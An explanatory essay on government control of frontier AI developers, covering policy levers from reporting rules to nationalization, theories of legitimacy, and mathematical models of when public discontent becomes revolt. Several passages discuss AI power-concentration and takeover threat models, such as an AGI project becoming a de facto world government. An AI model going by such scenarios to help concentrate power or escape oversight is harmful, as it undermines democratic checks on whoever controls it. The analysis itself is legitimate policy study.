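# Government control of transformative AI: legitimacy, public resistance and the limits of executive power

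## What government control of AI would mean and why people might resist it

Government control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a state's power to decide which AI systems companies may train, release or use, whether or not the state owns the companies. The United States already has some of this power. It is unclear whether it, or any other state, could take much more without people turning to violence to stop it. No state has yet taken over a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, so there is no direct precedent.

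The question matters because these companies may be about to build transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy, security and power would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A government might want control of it to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals and rival states, to use those capabilities itself, to slow the technology down, or to share out the profits. The same person could support one of these aims and oppose another.

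### From reporting duties to a state takeover

People who argue about "nationalizing" AI often mean different things by it. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in the Cairo Review, describes control as a continuum, with the formal seizure of a company at the far end.

Reporting requirements are among the mildest forms of government control. In 2023 President Joe Biden required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct parts of the economy for national security. Donald Trump's administration revoked the requirement on January 20, 2025, according to the news site PPC Land.

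A government can also set terms as a customer. In October 2026 the General Services Administration, a central US government purchasing agency, added a new clause to its contracts for language models. Officials can now test a supplier's model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend its use at any time, FedScoop reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Suppliers must report within 72 hours any security incident that may affect government data, but they keep ownership of the underlying models, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The agency's first draft, in March, had included an irrevocable license to use the systems for any lawful government purpose, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs*. In principle, a company that dislikes such terms can turn down the business, but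 Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 over military use of its models raised doubts about whether that holds in practice.

Pre-release access goes further, because it affects products meant for everyone. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, developers can give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out a mandatory license. But The Cairo Review observed that several AI executives reportedly believe officials now expect early access, and a government request may be harder to refuse because the government also controls exports and awards contracts.

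Export restrictions control who may use a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the company responded by switching off both models for everyone, so Americans lost access too.

Equity and board seats give the state influence inside a company. *Crossed Wires* (Daily Maverick, 2026) describes a version of Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock. The shares would go into a public fund that would hold votes and board seats.

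Compelled production means ordering a company to make something, or to serve the government first. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the first Trump administration used the Defense Production Act to build a federal stockpile of ventilators and protective equipment, as the journalist Spencer Ackerman recounted in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* (Forever Wars). For AI, the equivalent might be an order to reserve computing power for the military ahead of paying customers.

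A single state-run project would gather the leading researchers and machines under one government program. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Finally there is total nationalization, the transfer of a company's ownership and management to the state. France did this to a number of large firms in the 1980s and paid their owners heavily for them. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, make a conditional case for doing the same to two AI developers. (This is the data scientist Nathan Sanders, not the senator.)

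The order of these steps is only rough. An export order that takes effect overnight can affect a company's customers far more than a government shareholding they never notice.

### Owning a company and controlling it

A government can own part of a company without formally controlling it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares of the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake for about $8.9 billion. Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat, governance rights or special right to information.

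U.S. Steel is the reverse case. When Japan's Nippon Steel took it over in June 2025, the US government obtained the right to appoint an independent director and "consent rights" over specific matters, Fortune (2025) reported. These rights come with a "golden share" that carries at most nominal equity, and certain company actions need written consent from Trump or someone he designates, according to S&P Global. The administration has used these rights to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to Adam Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

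Controlling an AI developer means controlling who holds the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work, which anyone with a copy can run), who decides when to release it, and who may use it. A state could take all of those powers without buying any shares, or it could own half of every developer through a passive fund and have no say over what they release. Passive ownership would affect shareholders most, while state control would affect users and researchers most.

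This is why the distinction between total and soft nationalization matters. In soft nationalization, the state gradually gains control through contracts, export rules, equity stakes and orders, without taking full ownership. No single step has to look like a takeover, and the public may never be asked to approve or get a clear chance to object. By late 2026 the federal government had acquired stakes in 41 companies without congressional approval, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

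### Who expects a takeover, and who wants one

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a state takeover. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). The leading companies would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge their efforts, Congress would spend trillions, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought this could happen without literal nationalization, since the companies might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

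Aschenbrenner's argument was about security. He claimed that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, would be a decisive military technology, that private companies cannot protect it from Chinese spies, and that no democracy would leave such a weapon under the command of a company's chief executive. He was mainly predicting what officials would do once they grasped the stakes, and he compared the coming shift to March 2020, when the country shut down within weeks and Congress spent more than a tenth of GDP. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not yet passed, but the government's actions so far have been much more piecemeal than he described.

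Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, researchers at Convergence Analysis, predicted piecemeal control in 2024, when they set out the case for soft nationalization. They listed thirteen sets of policy levers, including oversight of daily operations, limits on customers, rules about computing power, vetting of staff and the purchase of shares. They argued that a government can get nearly everything it wants for national security by combining these, so it would turn to full ownership only as a last resort. Full ownership is also expensive and awkward, because Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had built their long-term plans around AI, and American policymakers have long preferred private competition to state management.

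The events of 2026 fit this account better than Aschenbrenner's, but they don't show what the US government would do if its officials came to believe that superintelligence was a year away. The obstacles Cheng and Katzke describe are mostly sacrifices that a government would have to make, and governments make enormous sacrifices when they are frightened enough.

Seth Herd, who researches how to keep advanced AI under human direction, thinks governments could take control more easily than either account implies. In his scenario, a couple of officials visit each leading company, say that nothing is official yet, and ask to follow its progress. The company agrees because it knows the state has a monopoly on force and broad laws about military technology. If those laws prove inadequate, legislators quickly change them. Herd is unsure whether this would be good. Fewer independent projects would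 mean fewer chances for a disaster, but governments would control the remaining projects and might race each other.

The political part of Herd's scenario is plausible, but the legal part is weakly supported, because he disclaims legal expertise and got his list of usable statutes from AI chatbots. The scenario also leaves out the risk of a later backlash. Informal pressure avoids a public fight partly because the public does not know about it, and people who find out later may be angrier than people who had the chance to argue about it openly.

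In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026), writing from the left, calls for an open fight over who owns AI. He argues that if AI is as vital to national security as its owners claim, it is too important for a few billionaires to own, and the state should take it from them without compensation. He calls this a "sovereignty question" and proposes using the Defense Production Act. He had been franker about the difficulties a year earlier, when he conceded that the act might not authorize outright nationalization, suggested contract prices just short of confiscation instead, and admitted that the idea had little political support.

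Many of the commenters who attacked his 2026 column on Instagram thought he was proposing a bailout and were angry that the owners might get paid. Social media comments are poor evidence of what the public thinks, but these suggest that the terms of a takeover could provoke as much anger as the takeover itself. The terms would also be hard to set, because a price that satisfies a court may look to everyone else like a gift to the owners.

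Thierer rejects all of this in the R Street Institute essay, arguing that state control would replace competition with political choices, reward companies for pleasing officials, weaken the United States against China, and give the government influence over what people can read and say. He uses "soft nationalization" more narrowly than Cheng and Katzke do, to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing, and he prefers broad taxes and general regulation. One of his main historical examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares until reformers in the Carter administration and Congress dismantled it. The board regulated airlines but did not own them, so the example is evidence against heavy regulation at least as much as against public ownership. His argument about speech is harder to answer, because an official who can delay a model's release can also let the developer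 know which answers from the model would speed it up.

### Who might resist, and how

Resistance here means any refusal to go along with a state's action, from a lawsuit to an armed attack. Violent opposition is resistance that uses or threatens force against people, or destroys property. Most resistance to a takeover would probably be nonviolent. The means of resisting would vary widely from person to person.

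Owners would go to court, lobby Congress and fund candidates. Ackerman expects them to fight both legally and politically. Some might not fight. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in early 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path (Futurism, *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*). Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* cites a report that by June Altman was among the executives in preliminary talks about voluntarily ceding shares to the government. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a limited public stake could give unpopular AI companies political cover.

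Staff can refuse defense work or resign, which could set back a government project more than a lawsuit would, because a state that seizes a data center still can't force researchers to come up with good ideas. The project Aschenbrenner describes would subject its researchers to extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. Many of them could earn very high pay elsewhere.

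Users can weaken the state's control without protesting or breaking the law, by switching to other models. The Cairo Review warns that each expansion of Washington's leverage makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive because users see them as less exposed to a sudden American order.

AI affects local communities because it needs land, water and electricity. Residents who object to a data center can fight its permits, protest at the gates or block the road. After a takeover, they would have the same complaint, but against the government instead of a company, and soldiers might be guarding the site.

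Officials can refuse as well. Judges can block an order, legislators can withhold money or investigate, and civil servants can stall. Aschenbrenner counts on generals refusing illegal orders as one of the checks that would make a government project safer than a private one. The same check could also stop the government from seizing a company.

Finally, armed individuals and groups might sabotage data centers or attack executives and officials. Even a few attackers could do serious damage. Someone who attacks an AI company because it is building AI at all is not resisting state control, and might even be calmer if the government stepped in. Public anger about AI can push a state toward control as well as obstruct it. Alex Karp, who runs the defense contractor Palantir, has warned that an industry that takes white-collar jobs while spurning the military will bring nationalization on itself.

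### Three claims and a rival

How far people go in resisting may depend on whether they think the government has the right to act. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a government has the right to rule or to give a particular order, while normative legitimacy is whether it actually has that right. The two can differ, since many people may support an unlawful seizure or see a justified order as tyranny.

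The hopeful case for government control, the one in which a state takes charge of transformative AI and no one gets hurt, rests on three claims:

1. A state has the means and the legal authority to take control.
2. People will not resist violently if they see the action as legitimate.
3. Wider understanding of AI risk makes people likelier to see it as legitimate.

Each could fail separately. A government may have the soldiers to take control of AI but no statute authorizing it to do so, which is roughly the situation in Herd's scenario if his reading of the law is wrong. The claim about violence is plausible for most people, but it needs to hold for the few who might burn down a data center, and they could be the ones whom no vote or court ruling would persuade.

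Understanding the risk better could raise resistance rather than lower it, if the state takes control in order to race ahead. Someone who believes that superintelligence might kill everyone has good reason to support a government that takes over the leading companies to slow them down, and equally good reason to oppose one that takes them over to beat China. Aschenbrenner's project is largely meant to beat China, though he wants it to use some of its lead for safety. To test whether understanding the risk raises or lowers resistance, a survey would therefore have to specify what the control is for, not just ask whether people favor "government control of AI".

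## What political theory says about the right to take control

People may obey a government order because they fear punishment, expect to benefit, or think the government has a right to give it. Political theorists have argued for centuries about where that right comes from. Their answers conflict, so a government takeover of an AI company could be legitimate by one theorist's standard and an abuse of power by another's.

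### Why anyone should obey

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber described three types of authority. Under traditional authority, people obey because they always have. Under charismatic authority, they obey out of devotion to a particular person, such as a prophet, warlord or party leader. Under legal authority, they obey because they believe the rules are valid and the officials who apply them are competent. Weber added that the pure types are rare in practice.

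A president who ordered the seizure of an AI company would rely mostly on legal authority. Soldiers and civil servants would carry out the order because it came from the president's office, whatever they thought of the president. If the legal basis looked weak, the president would have to rely on charisma, which influences only admirers.

Weber counted power as legitimate if the people involved believed it was, so perceived legitimacy was the only kind. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the political theorist David Beetham called Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". He objected that Weber's definition would make any government with good enough propaganda legitimate, and would imply that the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because of bad public relations. Beetham argued that power is legitimate when it fits the values people already hold,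 whether or not they have noticed the fit. He thought Britain's voting system had begun to lose legitimacy before the public acknowledged it, because election results had increasingly diverged from the votes cast.

Beetham set three tests for legitimate power. Power should follow established rules. Those in charge should be able to justify the rules by beliefs they share with the people under them. Those people should also have shown their consent through public acts, such as voting, swearing an oath or signing a contract. Each test is a matter of degree. The motive for consent doesn't matter, so an AI researcher who joins a government project purely for the salary still adds a little to its legitimacy.

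Shared justification may be the hardest of these to achieve for AI. Beetham thought it required a valid source of authority, rulers with suitable qualities, and an arrangement that serves people other than the rulers. Most Americans accept elections as a source of authority. But they rarely choose presidents for their ability to judge whether an AI model is safe, and they may disagree about whether racing China or slowing down would serve the general interest.

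Beetham also thought that social scientists should judge a government's legitimacy by the law, the society's values and what people have openly agreed to, all of which are public, rather than by asking people whether it is legitimate. This is a reasonable account of legitimacy but a poor guide to avoiding violence, because someone who mistakes a lawful takeover for a coup may still take up arms.

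In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify submitting one's will to someone else's. Cyr (2015), in *Functional and Existential Authorities*, writes that current debate about legitimacy centers on Raz's answer, the "service conception". Raz set two conditions for legitimate authority. First, people must do better, by the reasons they already have, when they follow the authority's orders than when they decide for themselves. Second, the matter must be one where acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. Under the second condition, a government would have no right to choose people's spouses, even though it might choose better than most of them would.

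When an authority meets both conditions, its order replaces the reasons behind it instead of adding to them. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. The board has already weighed the arguments on both sides, so members who accept its authority don't weigh them again each time they want to bring a toy.

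By Raz's standard, a government can have authority over some matters and not others. It might have authority over how an AI company guards its model weights, because intelligence agencies know more about foreign spies, but none over how the company tests a model for deception, if the company's researchers are better at that. Raz accepted that governments probably have less authority than they claim, and less than most people think.

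Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, and Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argue that Raz cannot account for the authority of democracies. An election is supposed to bind the losing side even if their candidate was better. Raz also considered the criticism that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled. This matters for AI because a well-run company could meet Raz's conditions more easily than a badly run elected government.

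### What moves people to comply

*Obeying the Law in America* (2001), by the psychologist Tom Tyler, summarizes research on why people obey the law. In 1990, Tyler had compared three influences on everyday compliance. The strongest was whether people thought the law was morally right, followed by whether they saw the authorities as legitimate, and then by the risk of getting caught. Tyler also cites a review by Robert MacCoun, in which people's estimates of that risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use.

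Tyler found that people judge the authorities largely by their procedures. He interviewed people in a Chicago traffic court, where judges commonly dismissed the cases of those who turned up in person. These people were angry even though they got no fine or record, because they had wanted a hearing. Studies suggest that people want a say, a neutral decision based on facts, respectful treatment, and officials who are honest and consider their needs. Procedural legitimacy comes from how officials reach a decision rather than from what the decision achieves. Its effects can last. In a 1997 study, people who felt that the police had treated them fairly were more likely to obey the law over the next six months.

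Tyler reports that people from different groups often disagree about fair outcomes but largely agree about fair procedures. This is encouraging, since no outcome of a takeover would please owners, researchers and frightened citizens alike. But findings about traffic tickets may not carry over to the seizure of a company, and morality had more influence than legitimacy in Tyler's own study. He points to Prohibition as an example of the trouble officials have when the law and public morality diverge. A polite hearing is unlikely to win over a researcher who thinks that a military AI project is evil. Threats could make things worse. Tyler and Mentovich (2023) warn in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* that they can weaken people's own commitment to rules and authorities.

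The political scientist Margaret Levi studied a much more demanding kind of compliance, military service, in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997). She argued that consent is contingent, and that people accept heavy demands when they trust the government to keep its promises and believe that others are doing their share. Conscription in Canada met fierce resistance in Quebec, where many French speakers already distrusted the federal government. By the same logic, seizing one AI company while leaving its rivals alone would give that company's staff a grievance, and making a voluntary testing scheme compulsory would give every developer a reason to doubt the government's next promise.

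### Acting before the law allows it

A president who thinks a dangerous model is days from release may not have time for fair procedures. John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) contains a classic defense of acting anyway. Locke used "prerogative" to mean a ruler's power to act for the public good where the law gives no direction, and sometimes against the law. He argued that rulers need this power because legislatures are slow and nobody can write laws for every accident. In his example, it may be right to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door from spreading.

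Locke's example of a ruler who pulls down a house to stop a fire is an imperfect comparison for government control of AI. Everyone in the street can see a fire, but most people would have to take the president's word for a danger inside an AI model. The ruler also destroys the house rather than taking it for his own use, so the example supports an order to stop training a model much better than it supports an order to finish the training under military command.

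Locke held that rulers could use prerogative only until the legislature could meet, and that the people could restrict it by law when rulers abused it. He judged a disputed use by whether it tended to help or hurt the people. He also repeated an old saying that good rulers are the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors treat the exceptions made for good rulers as precedents.

Enforcement is the weak point in Locke's account of prerogative. If a ruler abuses prerogative and also controls when the legislature meets, Locke thought there was "no judge on earth" to settle the matter. The people can only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means taking up arms. He expected this not to cause constant disorder, because most people would have to feel the harm first. But his final safeguard against a bad takeover is still violence, which a government would hope to avoid.

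The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, drew a harsher conclusion in *Political Theology* (1922). No law can describe every emergency in advance or list what it will take to end one. Someone therefore has to decide when normal law stops applying, and Schmitt held that whoever decides this is the real sovereign. He was probably right that someone must decide, but it doesn't follow that the same person should declare the emergency, choose the response and say when it is over.

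Constitutionalists want emergency powers to be granted by someone other than the person who uses them. In the Roman Republic, a consul named a dictator in a crisis, and the dictator's term lasted six months at most. Modern constitutionalists also want time limits, along with review by judges or legislators who don't answer to the executive. They can point to Germany, where the government suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire in 1933 and kept the decree in force until the Nazi regime fell.

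AI would strain both safeguards. Judges may not understand the technical evidence, and a time limit works only if someone can still make the government give up control when it expires. A government that used its six months to build superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to remove.

### The case for a takeover, step by step

The argument for a takeover without prior consent goes roughly like this:

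1. Advanced AI poses a grave risk.
2. Private companies cannot contain it.
3. The state can.
4. The state may therefore act before the public has consented.

The severity of the risk is uncertain. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, the research group where the philosopher William MacAskill works, says that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress becomes extremely rapid, is fairly likely. If the explosion were large enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. But nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated it would be, as the note acknowledges. A skeptic can object that this is too speculative a reason to seize a company. The usual reply is that governments often prepare for unlikely disasters, and that proof might come too late. Without some limit, though, that reasoning could let a small chance of catastrophe justify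 almost anything. Uncertainty is a better argument for inspections and pauses, which a government can reverse, than for seizure.

The case against private control is stronger. Forethought argues that nobody designed or tested corporate governance for handling political power. The East India Company did govern much of India, but its record is not reassuring. A chief executive whose AI obeyed him could outwit or ignore the board. Even if the company's normal governance survived, power would rest with its largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society.

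Forethought also argues, however, that a company is less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, because the company's own government has far more hard power, can monitor it, and can take it over by force if necessary. This is a reason to hesitate before a takeover, since afterwards nobody inside the country could restrain the project in the same way. Other countries might restrain it by threatening war or cutting off parts for making chips, but that is a poor substitute. Forethought replies that the government will probably intervene eventually anyway, and that a project set up in haste would be worse.

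To contain the risk, the state can shut down a data center by force, which no company can do to its rivals. It is much less clear that the state can make a powerful model safe, since it wouldn't understand a company's models just by seizing the company, and the seizure might drive away the people who do. A defender of the takeover could reply that the state can pay those people well, share safety research among former competitors, and end the race between American companies. But the state might then end up in a race with other governments, as Herd fears.

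Even if the state can contain the risk, it still needs a right to act before asking for consent. Its defenders could say that voters consented in advance by electing a president with emergency powers, and that Congress can vote on the takeover afterward. The advance consent is weak, since hardly anyone has voted with the seizure of an AI company in mind. A later vote counts for more, but only if legislators can realistically say no. If the government has already moved the company's staff to a military site and copied the model weights, Congress could not fully undo the takeover.

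Even if every step of the argument is correct, it only shows that the state may intervene. Keeping control after the danger has passed would need a separate argument.

### Are governments more legitimate than companies?

Forethought prefers a government-led project partly because, it argues, governments have "far more legitimacy than companies" to exercise political power, and democracy is the best approach to such power that anyone has tried. The claim about legitimacy is hard to dispute for democracies, because voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's chief executive.

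But a government can be far more legitimate than a company without having a right to unchecked power. Voters put a president into a system with courts, a legislature and another election in a few years. If control of AI let the president ignore all three, the vote would no longer authorize what the president did. Even if a government used AI to make everyone safe and rich, it might still have no right to the power it used. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, the philosopher Philip Pettit separates whether a state holds power rightfully from whether the society it creates is just, so an illegitimate state can create a broadly just order.

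Popularity would not be enough for legitimacy either, except on Weber's definition. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents thought it would be good to have a strong leader or the army in charge. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project.

Forethought favors a project run by a coalition of democracies, so that the others could object if one government became more authoritarian. It also wants the arrangement to be explicitly temporary, so that members would have to renegotiate it after some years, as the members of the satellite organization Intelsat did. These "weakly held" views concern one scenario, and Forethought does not argue that such a project would be best all things considered.

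### A seizure that turns out to be right

Imagine that intelligence officers tell the president that foreign agents inside an AI company will copy its best model by the weekend. That night, federal agents take over the company's offices and servers. The president cites national security, shows the public no evidence and doesn't tell Congress. A year later the government publishes the evidence, and it is sound.

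The seizure does badly on Beetham's tests. If no law allowed it, the president broke the rules, even if the evidence was good. An American court would probably turn to *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Publishing the evidence helps justify the action, since most people agree that a government should stop foreign spies, but Beetham asked whether rules are justified. A rule that lets presidents seize companies on secret evidence would also let them do so when the evidence is wrong.

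Nobody outside the government consented on the night it took control. Staff who later signed new contracts and legislators who later voted to fund the project would be giving some consent, whatever their motives. Mass resignations would make the takeover less legitimate.

The seizure does better by Raz's conditions. The staff already had good reasons to keep the model away from foreign agents, and as things turned out, they did this better by obeying than by trusting their own judgment. Keeping out spies is also hardly a matter where deciding for oneself is most important. But Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority meets his conditions. Otherwise, he wrote in a passage that Placani quotes, their belief in it is "haphazard". An engineer who found armed agents in the server room at 2 a.m. could not have known whether the president was protecting the model or stealing the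 company. The published evidence would not fully solve this problem, because a president can be right once without being reliable.

Placani doubts that Raz's conditions can ever give people the knowledge he demands. She argues that, at most, they give someone a reason to act *as if* an authority were legitimate, not a reason to believe that it is. Likewise, stepping aside might be sensible for the engineer, but it would not mean that the engineer accepted the president's right to be there.

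Locke would probably excuse the president because the seizure served the public good, but worry about a successor citing it to seize a company for worse reasons. On Schmitt's view, the president needed no court's approval to decide that there was an emergency. Tyler's findings suggest that many of the staff would stay angry even after the government published its evidence, because nobody had listened to them or been open with them, just as what should have been good news didn't placate the people in the Chicago traffic court.

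The theorists disagree most sharply about whether it matters that the president was right. It matters a great deal to Locke and Raz. But on Beetham's account, being right doesn't make up for breaking the rules, and Tyler's research suggests that people want a hearing even when the decision is right. The theorists also disagree about whose opinion counts. Raz thought that people can be mistaken about what authority is and who has it, whereas Weber defined legitimacy in a way that rules out that mistake. With a few months to prepare, a government could concentrate both on being right, as Raz would advise, and on listening and explaining, as Tyler would. In an overnight seizure, secrecy probably does more damage than speed, because a government that acts at midnight can still show its evidence to a judge in the morning.

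### What theory cannot predict

Political theory can't establish how people would behave during an actual takeover. Weber thought that obedience in practice owes a great deal to fear, hope and interests of every sort. Beetham agreed that people have mixed motives, and admitted that it can be hard to tell how much each one contributes. Many people might put up with an illegitimate seizure because they were scared, were busy or owned shares in a rival company. A few might attack a government that had done everything properly. Tyler's research is about ordinary compliance, and it doesn't rule out the possibility that one person could commit arson even if the government had won over nearly everyone else.

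Beetham thought that losing legitimacy harms those in power in predictable ways. A teacher whose pupils don't respect her spends the lesson keeping order instead of teaching, and a government that had to guard its own AI researchers might have a similar problem. Rulers who depend on force alone can also fall quickly once people stop believing that they will use it. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell once Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would not save them. Beetham could explain why those governments were fragile, but he conceded that nobody could have predicted when or how they would fall.

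## Models of when discontent turns into revolt

Social scientists have built mathematical models to explain why revolts like those of 1989 are so hard to predict. The models show how two equally discontented crowds can behave very differently, and why a quiet public can be a poor guide to what happens next. They can't be used to estimate the odds that Americans would rise up against a government takeover of AI, because nobody has measured the inputs they need.

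### One person in a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, assumes that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. In a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds run from 0 to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

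If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The crowd's average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

The general rule is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If 60% are rioting now, everyone with a threshold of 60% or lower will riot in the next round. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

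Granovetter thought the same reasoning applied to strikes, and it fits resignations too. A rich researcher with three job offers might quit an AI company on the day the government seized it, while a colleague whose visa depended on the job might wait until half the team had left.

Granovetter also assumed that people act exactly when the crowd reaches their threshold. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let simulated people make occasional mistakes, at an average rate of about 3%. They used groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25, distributed so that Granovetter's model gives especially erratic outcomes. Without mistakes, nearly everyone rioted in about a quarter of the groups, and the riot failed to spread in the rest. When people made mistakes, practically everyone in every group eventually joined, because sooner or later someone acted before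 their threshold was reached and brought the crowd up to the next person's threshold. Groups of ten stayed unpredictable. Mistakes could also start a riot in a crowd that had no instigator.

So in a protest of thousands, the average level of anger probably matters more than Granovetter's example suggests. Whether a research team of ten revolts could still depend on one colleague. Neither paper tested its model on real riots, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure thresholds beforehand, since people may not know their own.

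People can also respond only to actions they know about. Granovetter found that when a crowd could easily go either way, who knows whom can matter more than what people want. At a secure government site where researchers could not discuss their work across teams, one team might never learn that another had resigned.

### Why revolts surprise even the winners

The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that people who dislike a government will often support it in public while the opposition looks weak. They do so despite the discomfort of betraying their own views, because dissent is risky and one person's support hardly affects who rules. As the opposition grows, joining it becomes safer and more rewarding, so people switch sides, and each switch makes the next one easier. A minor event can therefore set off enough switching to bring down a government that looked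 secure.

The Iranian Revolution is Kuran's best example. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Afterwards, the Shah's corruption and brutal secret police made his fall seem inevitable. Kuran argues that a revolution exposes grievances people had been hiding, so historians can see causes that the participants could not.

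Kuran's theory is hard to test, because hidden discontent can explain almost any surprise in hindsight, and people who are quiet may simply be content. Americans have less need to hide their views than Iranians did under the Shah, since they can insult the president, answer anonymous polls and vote in secret. The theory probably applies better to officials and researchers involved in a government takeover of AI, who could lose their security clearances, and with them their careers, by objecting. The government might believe that its staff supported the project until a few prominent resignations showed otherwise.

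### How strong a government has to be

Economists use "global games" to study how people coordinate when each has a slightly different and imperfect view of the situation. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains that this uncertainty often leaves only one possible outcome. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) starts from a simple version in which many citizens each decide whether to attack the government. "Attack" can mean any action against it, including a peaceful strike.

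The government's strength, θ (theta), is the share of citizens who must attack to bring it down. Each attacker loses c, which is between 0 and 1, whatever the outcome, and gains 1 if the government falls. Citizens who stay at home gain and lose nothing, so attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least c.

Suppose everyone knows that θ is 0.5. People all attack and win if they expect everyone else to attack, but they all stay at home if they expect nobody else to. The model gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

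Now suppose nobody knows θ. Each citizen gets a private signal, x, which equals θ plus a random error of typical size σ (sigma), and has no other information about θ (a "flat prior"). Citizens attack if their signal is at or below a cutoff, x\*, and the government falls if its strength is at or below a cutoff, θ\*. Two conditions determine these cutoffs.

A citizen whose signal is exactly x\* must be undecided, which means putting the chance of success at exactly c:

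Φ((θ\* − x\*) / σ) = c

And when the government's strength is exactly θ\*, the share of citizens who attack must be just enough to topple it:

Φ((x\* − θ\*) / σ) = θ\*

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. The curve is symmetrical, so Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z). The terms inside Φ in the two equations are the same number with opposite signs, so:

θ\* = 1 − c

If c is 0.6, the cutoff is 0.4, and the government falls if toppling it takes 40% of citizens or fewer. If c is 0.8, the cutoff is 0.2. A government that takes 30% of citizens to topple would therefore fall at the lower cost and survive at the higher one. When private signals are very accurate, the size of the attack changes abruptly around the cutoff. With c at 0.6, nearly everyone attacks a government of strength 0.39, and hardly anyone attacks one of strength 0.41.

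A government can raise c without threatening anybody, because c is the cost of attacking divided by the gain from winning. Suppose that attacking costs 0.6 and that citizens value winning at 1. If the government convinces them that its control of AI protects them, they might value winning at only 0.75, so the relative cost rises to 0.8 and the cutoff falls to 0.2. If they decide instead that the government is racing to build something that could kill them, they might value winning at 2. The relative cost then falls to 0.3 and the cutoff rises to 0.7, which makes the government easier to topple even though its police and army are as strong as before.

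### What a public warning would do

A public warning about AI would change what people expect others to do. When a president speaks on television, viewers know that millions of others have heard the same speech. Angeletos and colleagues show that their model of revolt is sure to have a single outcome only if β ≥ α²/(2π), where β is the precision of people's private information and α is the precision of the beliefs they share. If shared beliefs become twice as precise, private information has to become four times as precise to keep the outcome unique. Otherwise the government could stand or fall, depending on what people expect others to do.

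Suppose the president announces that a company's newest model could help terrorists create a pandemic, and that federal agents have secured it. If viewers expect other people to accept this, anyone thinking of resisting will expect to be alone. But the speech might reveal that the government has lost track of several copies, or the company's best-known scientists might go on air an hour later to call the seizure a power grab. Viewers might then expect widespread resistance, and that expectation would encourage them to join. Sending the same information to each household in secret would have a weaker effect, because nobody would know what the neighbors had learned.

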